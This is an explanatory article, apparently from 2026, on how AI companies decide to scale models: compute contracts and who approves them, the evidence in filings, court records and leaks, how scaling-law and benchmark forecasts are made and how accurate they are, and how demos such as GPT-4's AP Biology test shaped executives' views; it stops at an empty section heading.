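# How AI companies decide to scale: from test results to executive spending

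## The decision, the people who make it and the records we have

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, improve them partly by scaling, which means training each new model with more computing power, and usually more data, than the one before. They must pay much of the cost before anyone knows how well the new model will work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had agreed by November 2026 to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Executives who make commitments this large have several kinds of evidence, including small experiments, test scores, demonstrations, revenue curves and the behavior of rivals. Outsiders know much less about how executives weigh this evidence.

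Compute is the industry's word for computing power. People measure it in chips, arithmetic operations, gigawatts of electricity or dollars. Training uses compute to produce or improve a model, and a training run is one continuous training job. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Post-training then turns the result into something useful, such as an assistant that follows instructions. Inference means running the finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers.

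Researchers judge models by their loss, by evaluations and by demonstrations. During training they watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and they fit curves called scaling laws to estimate how the loss should fall as compute grows. An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how dangerous it could be. Some evaluations are downstream benchmarks, which score the model on useful tasks such as coding or mathematics. In a demonstration, or demo, people watch a model do tasks, live or on video, and form an impression. A demo has no fixed test set, and the presenter usually picks the tasks.

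### Four kinds of commitment

The phrase "deciding to scale" covers at least four commitments, and their costs differ by a factor of more than a million.

Experiments are the cheapest use of compute. A researcher with an idea for a better training method tries it on a small model first. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an article based partly on off-the-record talks with leaders at AI companies, gives unusually exact figures for Tülu 3, an open project in which the research institute Ai2 post-trained the Llama 3.1 models in 2024. At least about 80% of the experiments used the version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and ran on 8 or 32 H100 chips for less than a day. About 19% used a 70-billion-parameter version for two or three days. Only a handful used the 405-billion-parameter version, on 256 chips for several days.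 If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, an assumption made only to give a sense of scale, an experiment on the small version cost at most about $2,300. The whole project, which kept 100 to 600 chips busy for four to five months, cost between $0.9 million and $6.5 million in chip time. Researchers and their team leads can approve small experiments themselves, within a budget that the head of research controls, and they lose a day if the idea fails.

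A large training run needs agreement from more people. According to Interconnects, pretraining teams get only a few big runs a year, so anyone with an improvement has to fit it into the next one, and a small group of technical leads makes the final choices about the model's design and data. Its author thinks information about what works has to flow upward from these teams. Leaders sometimes order a technical choice that the experiments do not support, and the author considers this a way to fail but acknowledges that it sometimes works.

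The research head and the chief executive, who control the chips, probably decide the size and starting date of the run. Companies hardly ever document this approval and seldom publish the cost of a single run. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei imagined a model that cost $1 billion to train and a successor that cost $10 billion, and called the numbers stylized. Approval is partly reversible because a company can halt a run and resume it from a saved copy, but it can't recover the weeks and chip time already used.

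Multi-year contracts for chips and data centers involve the largest sums. The chief executive and the finance chief normally lead on these, the board would be expected to approve them, and an outside funder may have to supply the money. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements last from one to 20 years, and that some of the capacity starts only between 2028 and 2031. Many contracts in the industry are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for the capacity even if it goes unused. Kahn found that much of Anthropic's contracted spending is on these terms, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice.

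Some of these contracts are easier to leave than the totals suggest. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's share-sale filing quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the value of Anthropic's conditional or terminable arrangements at $213.8 billion. Some of those depend on a supplier first finding financing or finishing its buildings. Such commitments are closer to options than to debts, so a headline total is a better measure of an executive's confidence if it excludes them.

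Releasing a model is the fourth commitment and requires the least money at the time. The chief executive usually decides, with advice from the heads of research, product and safety. The board may not be involved. According to court filings reported by GeekWire, two OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it from screenshots on social media. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the launch as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

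That launch also committed OpenAI to supplying compute, planned or not. About two months later, Altman told Microsoft that ChatGPT had reached its capacity limit of six million daily users and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights (the file of parameters), it can't recall other people's copies.

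### The order of the decisions

When the largest sums are involved, a company commits to buying chips before an experiment has succeeded or executives have approved a big training run. Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data center takes "a year or two", and that "you decide the amount of compute first". The company has a target for how to split that compute between training and inference, but customer demand determines the actual split.

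Amodei illustrated this with a toy model. Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on compute and plans to use half for training and half for inference. The $50 billion of inference supports $150 billion of revenue, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. If customers use only $30 billion of inference, at the same ratio of revenue to inference, revenue falls to $90 billion, research gets the remaining $70 billion of compute, and the company loses $10 billion. If customers want $70 billion of inference, profit rises to $110 billion and research gets only $30 billion of compute. The company spends $100 billion on compute in all three cases because it fixed that amount before the year began. In this model, a large research budget can result from a sales forecast that was too high rather than from any research finding.

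Anthropic's accounts fit the claim that companies commit to capacity early. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 30, 2026 the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and had spent $482 million on property and equipment in the preceding six months. Nobody can have test results from the models that will run on capacity starting in 2028 or later, because those models do not exist yet.

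So test results may influence how a company uses its compute more than how much it buys, though there are reasons to doubt this hypothesis. Executives who sign a contract today have seen years of earlier results, and a steady trend in those results could persuade them to buy more even if no single test was decisive. Results also affect purchases indirectly, because better models bring in revenue that pays for contracts. When Amodei explained to Patel how Anthropic chooses an amount, he described its revenue growth, which had been about tenfold a year. He was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly revenue would follow, and he gave that doubt as the reason for not buying more.

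The lead time also varies. SpaceX began supplying Anthropic in the same month that the two companies signed. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, which contributed to an operating loss of $567 million. A company can therefore still add compute late if it pays more. Cape Fear Advisors described this short-term compute as what Anthropic buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, which again suggests that customer demand drives these purchases more than test scores do.

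We can test the hypothesis by looking at what changed just before a company changed its orders. If purchases jump after a surprising evaluation or demonstration and shrink after a disappointing training run, the hypothesis is wrong or at least too strong. If purchases follow revenue, available financing and rivals' announcements, while test results mainly determine which team gets the chips, the hypothesis holds.

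### The records and their biases

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from people who had a reason to disclose it.

Court exhibits offer the closest view of these decisions. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case made public emails, text messages, slide decks and sworn testimony, including Microsoft's internal arguments about funding OpenAI. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the documents. Most of the messages date from the time of the decisions and were not written for the public, so they are less likely than later recollections to give a tidied-up version of the reasons. But Musk's side chose this set of exhibits to support its claims, which OpenAI disputes, so emails that made the defendants look careful were less likely to be included. Some details are also redacted. In one 2017 thread, a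 Microsoft executive rejected an OpenAI request for servers as too expensive, but the public version omits the cost.

Securities filings are a better source of information about money. A US company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, called a Form S-1, and investors can sue over material misstatements in it. That gives the company a reason to get its figures right and to list every risk its lawyers can think of. The regulator does not check this work on investors' behalf, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. The cover also details formal powers. A trust with no financial stake will elect a majority of the directors, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.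 A reader can learn from these voting rules who could block a contract, but not what those people saw before they approved one.

A filing is also a sales document. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called most such filings repetitious boilerplate and argued that Anthropic had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the filing is a poor guide to how much safety findings matter inside the company, even if its financial accounts are accurate.

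Two totals for spending commitments are comparable only if they cover the same dates and the same kinds of contract. From the same October filing, Forlini calculated total commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn calculated a total of up to $750 billion that included chip leases. A week later, the first amendment listed $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, including deals signed after September 30. Anthropic had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) by November 17.

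OpenAI has disclosed less to the public. It filed for its own share sale confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so the filing stays private until the company publishes it. The press has instead reported figures from OpenAI's presentations to investors. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that the company's planned compute spending rose from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in a July presentation. These are plans, which the company can revise without breaking any contract.

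Executives explain their reasoning at length in interviews, which they give to persuade investors, recruits and customers. Amodei told Patel that some rivals seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand the risks they were taking. He offered no evidence for this, named no company and declined to give exact figures for Anthropic. His account of how the industry works is still useful because it is specific enough to check against the later filings, but his judgment of which companies are prudent deserves much less weight.

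Leaks can reveal disagreements that no company would announce. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed targets for revenue and users. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had reportedly told colleagues that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. Quartz (2026), citing the same report, said directors had begun to examine the data-center deals more closely and to question Altman's drive for more. Altman and Friar answered, "This is ridiculous", and said they were "totally aligned" on buying as much compute as they could, according to The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. In the quoted reply, they deny a rift but don't address the missed targets. Friar could have raised the concern and still supported the purchases, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

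A leaked document is stronger evidence than an anonymous description of a conversation. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified them. The accounts show an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion.

Company policies are the last main type of record. A scaling policy sets out which safeguards or decisions must follow when a model reaches a stated level of danger. Companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them, and a written rule doesn't prove that executives followed it. Other records sometimes help outsiders check. In an amended filing quoted by Rijo, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The filing links a policy term to a dated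 statement made under legal liability, so outsiders can look for what the company did next.

None of these sources contains the complete board papers for a major compute purchase, which would show the forecast that directors received, the alternatives, the objections and the vote. The sources also lack the spreadsheet that Amodei mentioned and a full list of the training runs that executives turned down. Proposals that companies don't pursue leave few records, so companies may look more eager to scale than they are. Some decisions may never have had a board paper. For example, Altman acknowledged that he probably did not email the directors about the release of ChatGPT.

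## Forecasting a large training run from small ones

Researchers cannot test a large model before they train it, so they train small ones and extrapolate. This works well for loss, which they have predicted for much larger runs with errors of one or two percent and sometimes less. Predicting the skills that customers pay for is harder. Published forecasts for reinforcement learning, which uses a growing amount of compute, extrapolate only a little beyond the runs they are based on.

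### From small runs to a large one

A team starts with a recipe, meaning the network design, the mix of training text and the rules for adjusting the training settings as the model grows. It trains several small models with this recipe, each with a few times more compute than the last, and measures their final loss on text kept out of training. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.70 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7%, and a loss of 2.20 to about 11%.

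The team then fits a curve to these results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a common form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute and L(C) is the final loss of a model trained with that much compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term, aC^b, is the part of the loss that more compute can remove. The exponent b is negative and determines how fast this part shrinks, and a is the size of this part when C = 1. The units of C are arbitrary, and a convenient choice is to make C = 1 for the planned large run.

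Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.5, b = −0.05 and c = 1.7. A run with one ten-thousandth of the target compute has C^b = 10^0.2, or about 1.58. Multiplying by 0.5 and adding 1.7 gives a loss of 2.49. Runs with one hundred-thousandth and one millionth of the target compute have losses of 2.59 and 2.70. At the target compute, where C = 1, the forecast is 0.5 + 1.7 = 2.20. The table compares this curve with two others.

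| Compute (target = 1) | a = 0.50, b = −0.05, c = 1.70 | a = 0.55, b = −0.04, c = 1.70 | a = 0.70, b = −0.04, c = 1.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2.70 | 2.66 | 2.70 |
| 0.00001 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 2.59 |
| 0.0001 | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 1 (forecast) | 2.20 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

The curve with a = 0.55 has the same floor as the original and also passes through the result of the largest small run, but its exponent is −0.04. It forecasts 2.25, only 0.05 above the original forecast. On the original curve, a model reaches 2.25 with about 15% of the target compute, so a company that expected 2.20 and got 2.25 would have paid nearly seven times the cost that curve implies for that result.

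The curve with a = 0.70 is harder to rule out because it matches all three small runs to two decimal places, so the team can't tell from these runs whether the floor is 1.70 or 1.48. The difference changes this forecast by only 0.02, but it matters more if the company uses the curve to plan a still larger run. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) studies this problem, in which several curves fit the same data about equally well. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), uncertainty about the exponent makes a forecast less certain the further it extends beyond the small runs, and having to estimate the floor adds to the uncertainty.

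To choose between recipes, a team can fit a curve for each one and compare the forecasts at full size. Comparing the small models directly takes less compute but can lead the team to pick the wrong recipe. For example, a second recipe might have the same floor of 1.7, an exponent of −0.04 and a loss of 2.47 at one ten-thousandth of the target. It beats the first recipe's 2.49 at that size, but its forecast loss for the large run is 2.23, worse than the first recipe's 2.20.

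Before relying on a curve, the team can check it against medium-sized runs left out of the fit and repeat some small runs from different random starting points. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* describes both checks as ways to catch a bad curve before it affects a larger budget. If the curve passes, leaders can compare the forecast loss with the cost of the run, but they still have to judge what that loss is worth, which the curve doesn't measure.

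### How accurate loss forecasts have been

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. It fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of its own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI reported "high accuracy" and published a chart in which GPT-4 lies close to the curve.

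OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any partial results from it. The forecast therefore can't have persuaded anyone to begin the run, although earlier unpublished ones may have helped. The report gives a more technical reason for the forecasting. Tuning a very large model by trial and error is impractical, so OpenAI wanted training methods that behaved the same way at every size, and it compared the forecasts with the final run to gain confidence in its training.

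OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions, using models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Within each group, it averaged the logarithm of the pass rate and found that this average also followed a power law in compute. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate and most of the others were nearly as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

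OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a past bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Among earlier OpenAI models, larger ones had done worse on the test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a simple extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a further decline. The report also contains no advance forecast for the exam results it features, such as a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%.

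The report argues that knowing a model's abilities before training can "improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment," but does not mention the decision to pay for the run. OpenAI said it hoped to register predictions for a range of capabilities before future large runs, and wanted this to become a common goal in the field.

There is now better public evidence on forecasting loss. Marin, an open research project, trained a series of models called Delphi partly to test such forecasts. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters. *Meta Models* (2026) describes 81 small runs and seven larger ones, the largest of which used 333 times the compute of any small run. Marin's forecast was off by an average of 0.018 across the seven larger runs, while a standard curve fitted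 to the same 81 small runs was off by 0.149, about eight times as much. A team can therefore have good small runs and still get a poor forecast if it uses the wrong fitting method.

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law to 221 runs from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study. These runs were of models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the paper tested the curve on larger models left out of the fit. The average error was 1.34%, or 0.79% with a more flexible curve. This test is easier than Marin's because anyone choosing the method could already see the results of the large runs.

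Wrong conclusions from small runs have also led companies to plan large runs badly. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI concluded that as compute grows, model size should grow much faster than the amount of training data. The Chinchilla study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) say in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the OpenAI conclusion led companies to undertrain early language models, which were too large for the amount of data used to train them. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as how each team counted parameters and tuned its training settings.

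Lourie and colleagues then investigated how small a useful experiment can be. They fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. The law was clear with 64, but they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. Small models were more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

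Even well-tuned curves became unreliable far from the data. The team fitted several curves to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the small models but diverged at larger sizes because their estimates of the floor varied widely. The illustrative table shows the same weakness, with floors of 1.70 and 1.48 fitting equally well. Commercial teams have larger models to learn from, but they also want to forecast further ahead in absolute terms, so they probably can't avoid the problem entirely.

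### From loss to useful skills

Customers pay for working code, correct answers or finished tasks, so an executive who approves a training run is betting that a lower loss will improve these results. On average over many years it has, but it is much harder to predict which skills will improve and by how much.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They found that performance followed a nearly straight line, after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss, on only 18 of the tasks. On the others, scores got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to show a clear pattern, or had no trend. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that no simple family of curves can describe all these patterns, and they propose training a neural network to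 make the forecasts.

The 2025 paper also shows that changing the data used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when the team measured loss on text from C4. When it measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed better. An executive who saw only one of these results could choose the wrong training data.

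The 39% figure is not a general failure rate, because the paper reuses results from two existing projects and some of the irregularity came from the design of the experiments. For example, BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but it showed a clearer trend in the other, which covered a wider range. Still, the result means a team should demonstrate a trend on a particular benchmark, with its own setup, before relying on it.

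One response is to predict benchmark accuracy directly from compute, without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, does this with the formula −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The researchers ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and used 12 benchmarks. For models larger than those used in the fit, the average error was about 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

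They also tried the usual method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Its errors were about three times as large. Mistakes in the loss forecast carried over into the accuracy forecast and grew. Yet this method often fitted the small models better, so a close fit to past results is weak evidence that a forecast will be right.

These results are encouraging, but the forecasts did not extend far beyond the fitted models. The largest test model used only 6.7 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, compared with at least 1,000 times for OpenAI's HumanEval forecast. The team also kept the training data and method fixed, and dropped results that were barely better than guessing. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured how far ahead such forecasts could be made in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, using a family of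 open models called Pythia. For math problems, forecasts from compute were reliable only if the fit included a model trained with at least about one hundredth of the target's compute. If that held for a run costing $1 billion, the company would have to spend around $10 million on one preparatory run to get a reliable forecast.

Forecasting far beyond the small runs is difficult partly because small models fail hard tests completely. If they all score close to zero, their scores contain almost no information about when a larger model will start to succeed. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues got around this by giving the models help. In one version they put part of a correct solution in the prompt, and in another they let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. They tested each model with different amounts of help and fitted a single formula relating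 the score to both compute and help. They then set the help to zero in the formula to forecast the score on the ordinary test.

The team used Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to predict the GSM8K score of the one trained with 10²³. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the target's compute only reduced that error to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

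Ordinary forecasts can also be much too high. For one family of Qwen models, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest predicted a score close to 100% on a competition mathematics test, but the true score was 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Anyone who approved a run because of the ordinary curve would have got a much lower score than they expected, and they could not have detected the error from the two small models' scores.

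Forecasting with hints requires problems with verified solutions, which are harder to write as models improve. Of the five model families, only Delphi was built as a proper series for scaling experiments. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points when the team averaged several small runs at each compute budget, but 10.2 points with one run at each. The tests used written problems with definite answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues left long tasks by AI agents to future work, although such tasks are a large part of what companies now sell.

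A research leader often needs to know only which of two training recipes is better. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict this. For each pair among 25 training datasets, they checked whether the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters. The predictions were most reliable on benchmarks where scores were spread widely across models and fluctuated little from one moment of training to the next. The ratio of spread to fluctuation had a correlation of 0.791 with the share of pairs ranked correctly.

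Some widely used scores were poor predictors when measured on small models. With models of 150 million parameters, GSM8K accuracy identified the better training data for the larger model only 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. This rose to 76.7% when the team measured how much probability the small models gave to the correct answers, rather than whether they solved the problems. On a harder set of math problems, the same change raised the share of correct choices from 51% to 90%. A company could therefore choose training data much more reliably from the same small runs by changing what it measures.

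Loss may still be useful for comparing models that differ only in design. Lourie and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities if they have the same loss, even when their designs differ. On that basis, in 2026 they revisited the question of where to put normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network. Pre-norm, which puts these layers before the main operations in each block, worked better than the alternative, post-norm, at the sizes they tested. Pre-norm also stayed ahead at larger sizes when they fitted both curves with a shared loss floor, but when they let each design have its own floor, the curves suggested that post-norm would eventually do better at sizes far beyond the tests.

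They chose pre-norm because post-norm was harder to tune and the curves were most reliable near the data. That seems sensible, but the fitted curves alone were not enough to decide, and the choice relied on the judgment of people who knew the history of the question. The method also stops working when the recipes differ in their data, because the same loss no longer implies the same abilities. This is a serious restriction, since choosing data is one of a pretraining team's main jobs.

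### Forecasting reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a grader scores its answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Companies use it to produce reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) described the methodology for scaling this training as "more art than science". The Meta-led team used more than 400,000 hours of chip time trying to make it predictable.

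A power law fitted the results poorly, because a pass rate can't exceed 100% and usually levels off earlier. The team used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. For example, a hypothetical model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and B = 1 reaches 40% at C_mid, but only 52% with four times as much compute.

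In the largest experiment, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 chip-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the second half of the run closely followed the forecast. A larger model also stayed near its curve when the team extended training from 16,000 to 45,000 hours. Estimates of the ceiling from three repeated runs agreed to within about 0.02.

Early results were again a poor guide to which recipe was best. Training on small batches of problems looked better at first but levelled off sooner. Some small-batch runs stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on problems like those in training kept rising. Technical details could also change the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, using a more precise number format in one layer raised the estimate from 52% to 61%. A forecast made with one recipe is therefore of little use for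 predicting the results of another, and a company that changes its method halfway through needs to fit a new curve.

Khatri and colleagues forecast only two to three times as far as they had already trained, within the same run and for the same model. This can help a manager decide whether to continue a run, but by then the company has spent between a third and a half of the money. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, and most of the work concerned mathematics. An executive who wants to know what a larger pretrained model will gain from reinforcement learning would need a forecast that combines pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement learning data, which the team lists as future work.

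Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that, for single agents, the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute. This suggests that reinforcement learning is not inherently unpredictable, but it doesn't yet give companies a forecast like the one for GPT-4's loss.

### Orion and the move to reasoning models

OpenAI's next very large pretrained model after GPT-4 was called Orion internally. In November 2024, the technology publication The Information reported that some employees who had tested Orion found it improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some researchers thought it was not reliably better at certain tasks, including coding. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

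GPT-4.5 was hard to sell because OpenAI already had a cheaper model that scored higher on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test. In the company's own launch figures, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, up from 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time. But o3-mini, a reasoning model released a month earlier, scored 87.3%. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $1.10 for o3-mini. In April 2025 it announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers that July.

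OpenAI did not publish a loss forecast for Orion with the release, so outsiders can't tell whether the loss was higher than expected. A run can also meet its forecast and still disappoint. On the illustrative curve with an exponent of −0.05, ten times the target compute would lower the loss only from 2.20 to 2.15. Even if that forecast were exactly right, customers might barely notice the difference on the tasks they cared about. They might also have a cheaper alternative by the time the model was ready, which a scaling law for a single recipe can't predict either.

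OpenAI was already investing in an alternative, reasoning models. It had released a preview of its first, o1, in September 2024, before the reports about Orion. Sam Altman said in February 2025 that GPT-4.5 would be the company's last model without this kind of reasoning. Khatri and colleagues note that compute for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok-3 and Grok-4. Reinforcement learning had used little compute to begin with. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used only 3.75% as much compute to train R1-Zero with reinforcement learning as it did to pretrain the model.

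Orion alone is unlikely to have caused the shift, since o1 must have been in development for some time. But Orion's weak reception probably made the shift easier to defend inside the company. Companies were also moving compute toward the kind of training they were least able to forecast. That training had produced large gains and still cost much less than pretraining, which seems to have mattered more to them than the lack of a reliable curve for predicting its results.

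In January 2025, between the first reports about Orion and its release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. Orion's disappointing training run seems to have affected how OpenAI meant to use its chips more than how many it wanted.

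## Demonstrations, internal use and misleading test scores

After a training run, executives no longer have to rely on forecasts. They can try the model, watch a colleague use it, or ask what it has done for their staff. Most people find this more convincing than a loss curve, and it can reveal things benchmarks leave out, such as whether the model can handle a badly worded request. But it is easy to form the wrong impression this way.

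Suppose a model succeeds at half the tasks of a given kind. A presenter who tries 20 of them in private will find about ten that work and can show five of those, so the audience sees no failures. Choosing the tasks at random would help, but five is still very few, since a model that succeeds 55% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of getting all five right. A benchmark score includes the failures and can be compared with an older model's score, whereas someone watching a demo usually has only a vague memory of what the older model could do.

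### GPT-4 and the biology exam

One demonstration in 2022 avoided some of these problems. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. In his essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, republished by the human-resources association SHRM, he recalled challenging the team in mid-2022 to produce a model that could pass the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, without being trained specifically on its questions. He thought the exam tested critical thinking as well as memory, said that a pass would be "a true breakthrough", and expected it to take two or three years.

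In September OpenAI showed Gates its new model, GPT-4, which correctly answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from the exam. GeekWire reported that it also aced the written questions. Gates later called the recent progress in AI the biggest advance in technology since the graphical user interface, which replaced typed commands with windows and icons.

Gates had picked the AP Biology exam himself, months ahead, so OpenAI couldn't simply show him whatever the model did best. But the exam was less useful for measuring how much the models had improved. In the results OpenAI published in March 2023, GPT-4 got the top grade of 5, but the older GPT-3.5 got a 4, which is also a pass. By the standard Gates had set, the older model would have counted as a breakthrough too. The bar exam would have shown the difference between the two models more clearly, because their scores on it were far apart.

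Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had formed his opinion a few weeks earlier. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), he said that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022 and that its importance was "very obvious from the first moment we talked to it". Its range impressed him most, because he could ask it any question and get a fairly sensible answer, and it got a 5 in AP Biology. He expected it to change the world over several years rather than at once. Later events have supported him, but he gave this account four years afterwards, while promoting a new model, and people who turn out to be right tend to remember being more certain than they were.

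GPT-4 had already been trained, so neither man's impression can have influenced the decision to train it. Such impressions could still affect later decisions, including Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023.

### OpenAI's misjudgment of ChatGPT

OpenAI's staff misjudged how the public would react to a model weaker than the one they were using. When the company released ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, at the end of November 2022, staff had been using GPT-4 since the summer. Brockman told Stratechery that whenever staff get a new model, they see only the flaws in the old one, and he summed up their attitude as "I can't imagine anyone would ever want to use it". He said his "prediction error" was failing to foresee that people would love ChatGPT.

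OpenAI had also tested ChatGPT with about 200 people before the release, and had to pay them to use it. Brockman thought anyone who looked closely could have found some signs of demand, but the results were discouraging overall.

Neither OpenAI's staff nor its paid testers were a good guide to what the public would do. Staff compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which hardly anyone outside the company had seen, while most of the public had never used anything as good as GPT-3.5. Because the testers were paid, it was hard to tell which of them would have used ChatGPT anyway. OpenAI could have learned more by ending the payments and counting how many testers kept coming back.

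Brockman wanted the launch to test the systems that serve the model to users before GPT-4 came out the following March. Demand broke one system after another. The login system became a bottleneck, and staff hurried to move more efficient inference code from research into the product. They had been right that GPT-3.5 was much worse than GPT-4, but they wrongly concluded from this that few people would want it, so OpenAI was unprepared.

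### Anthropic's measures of internal use

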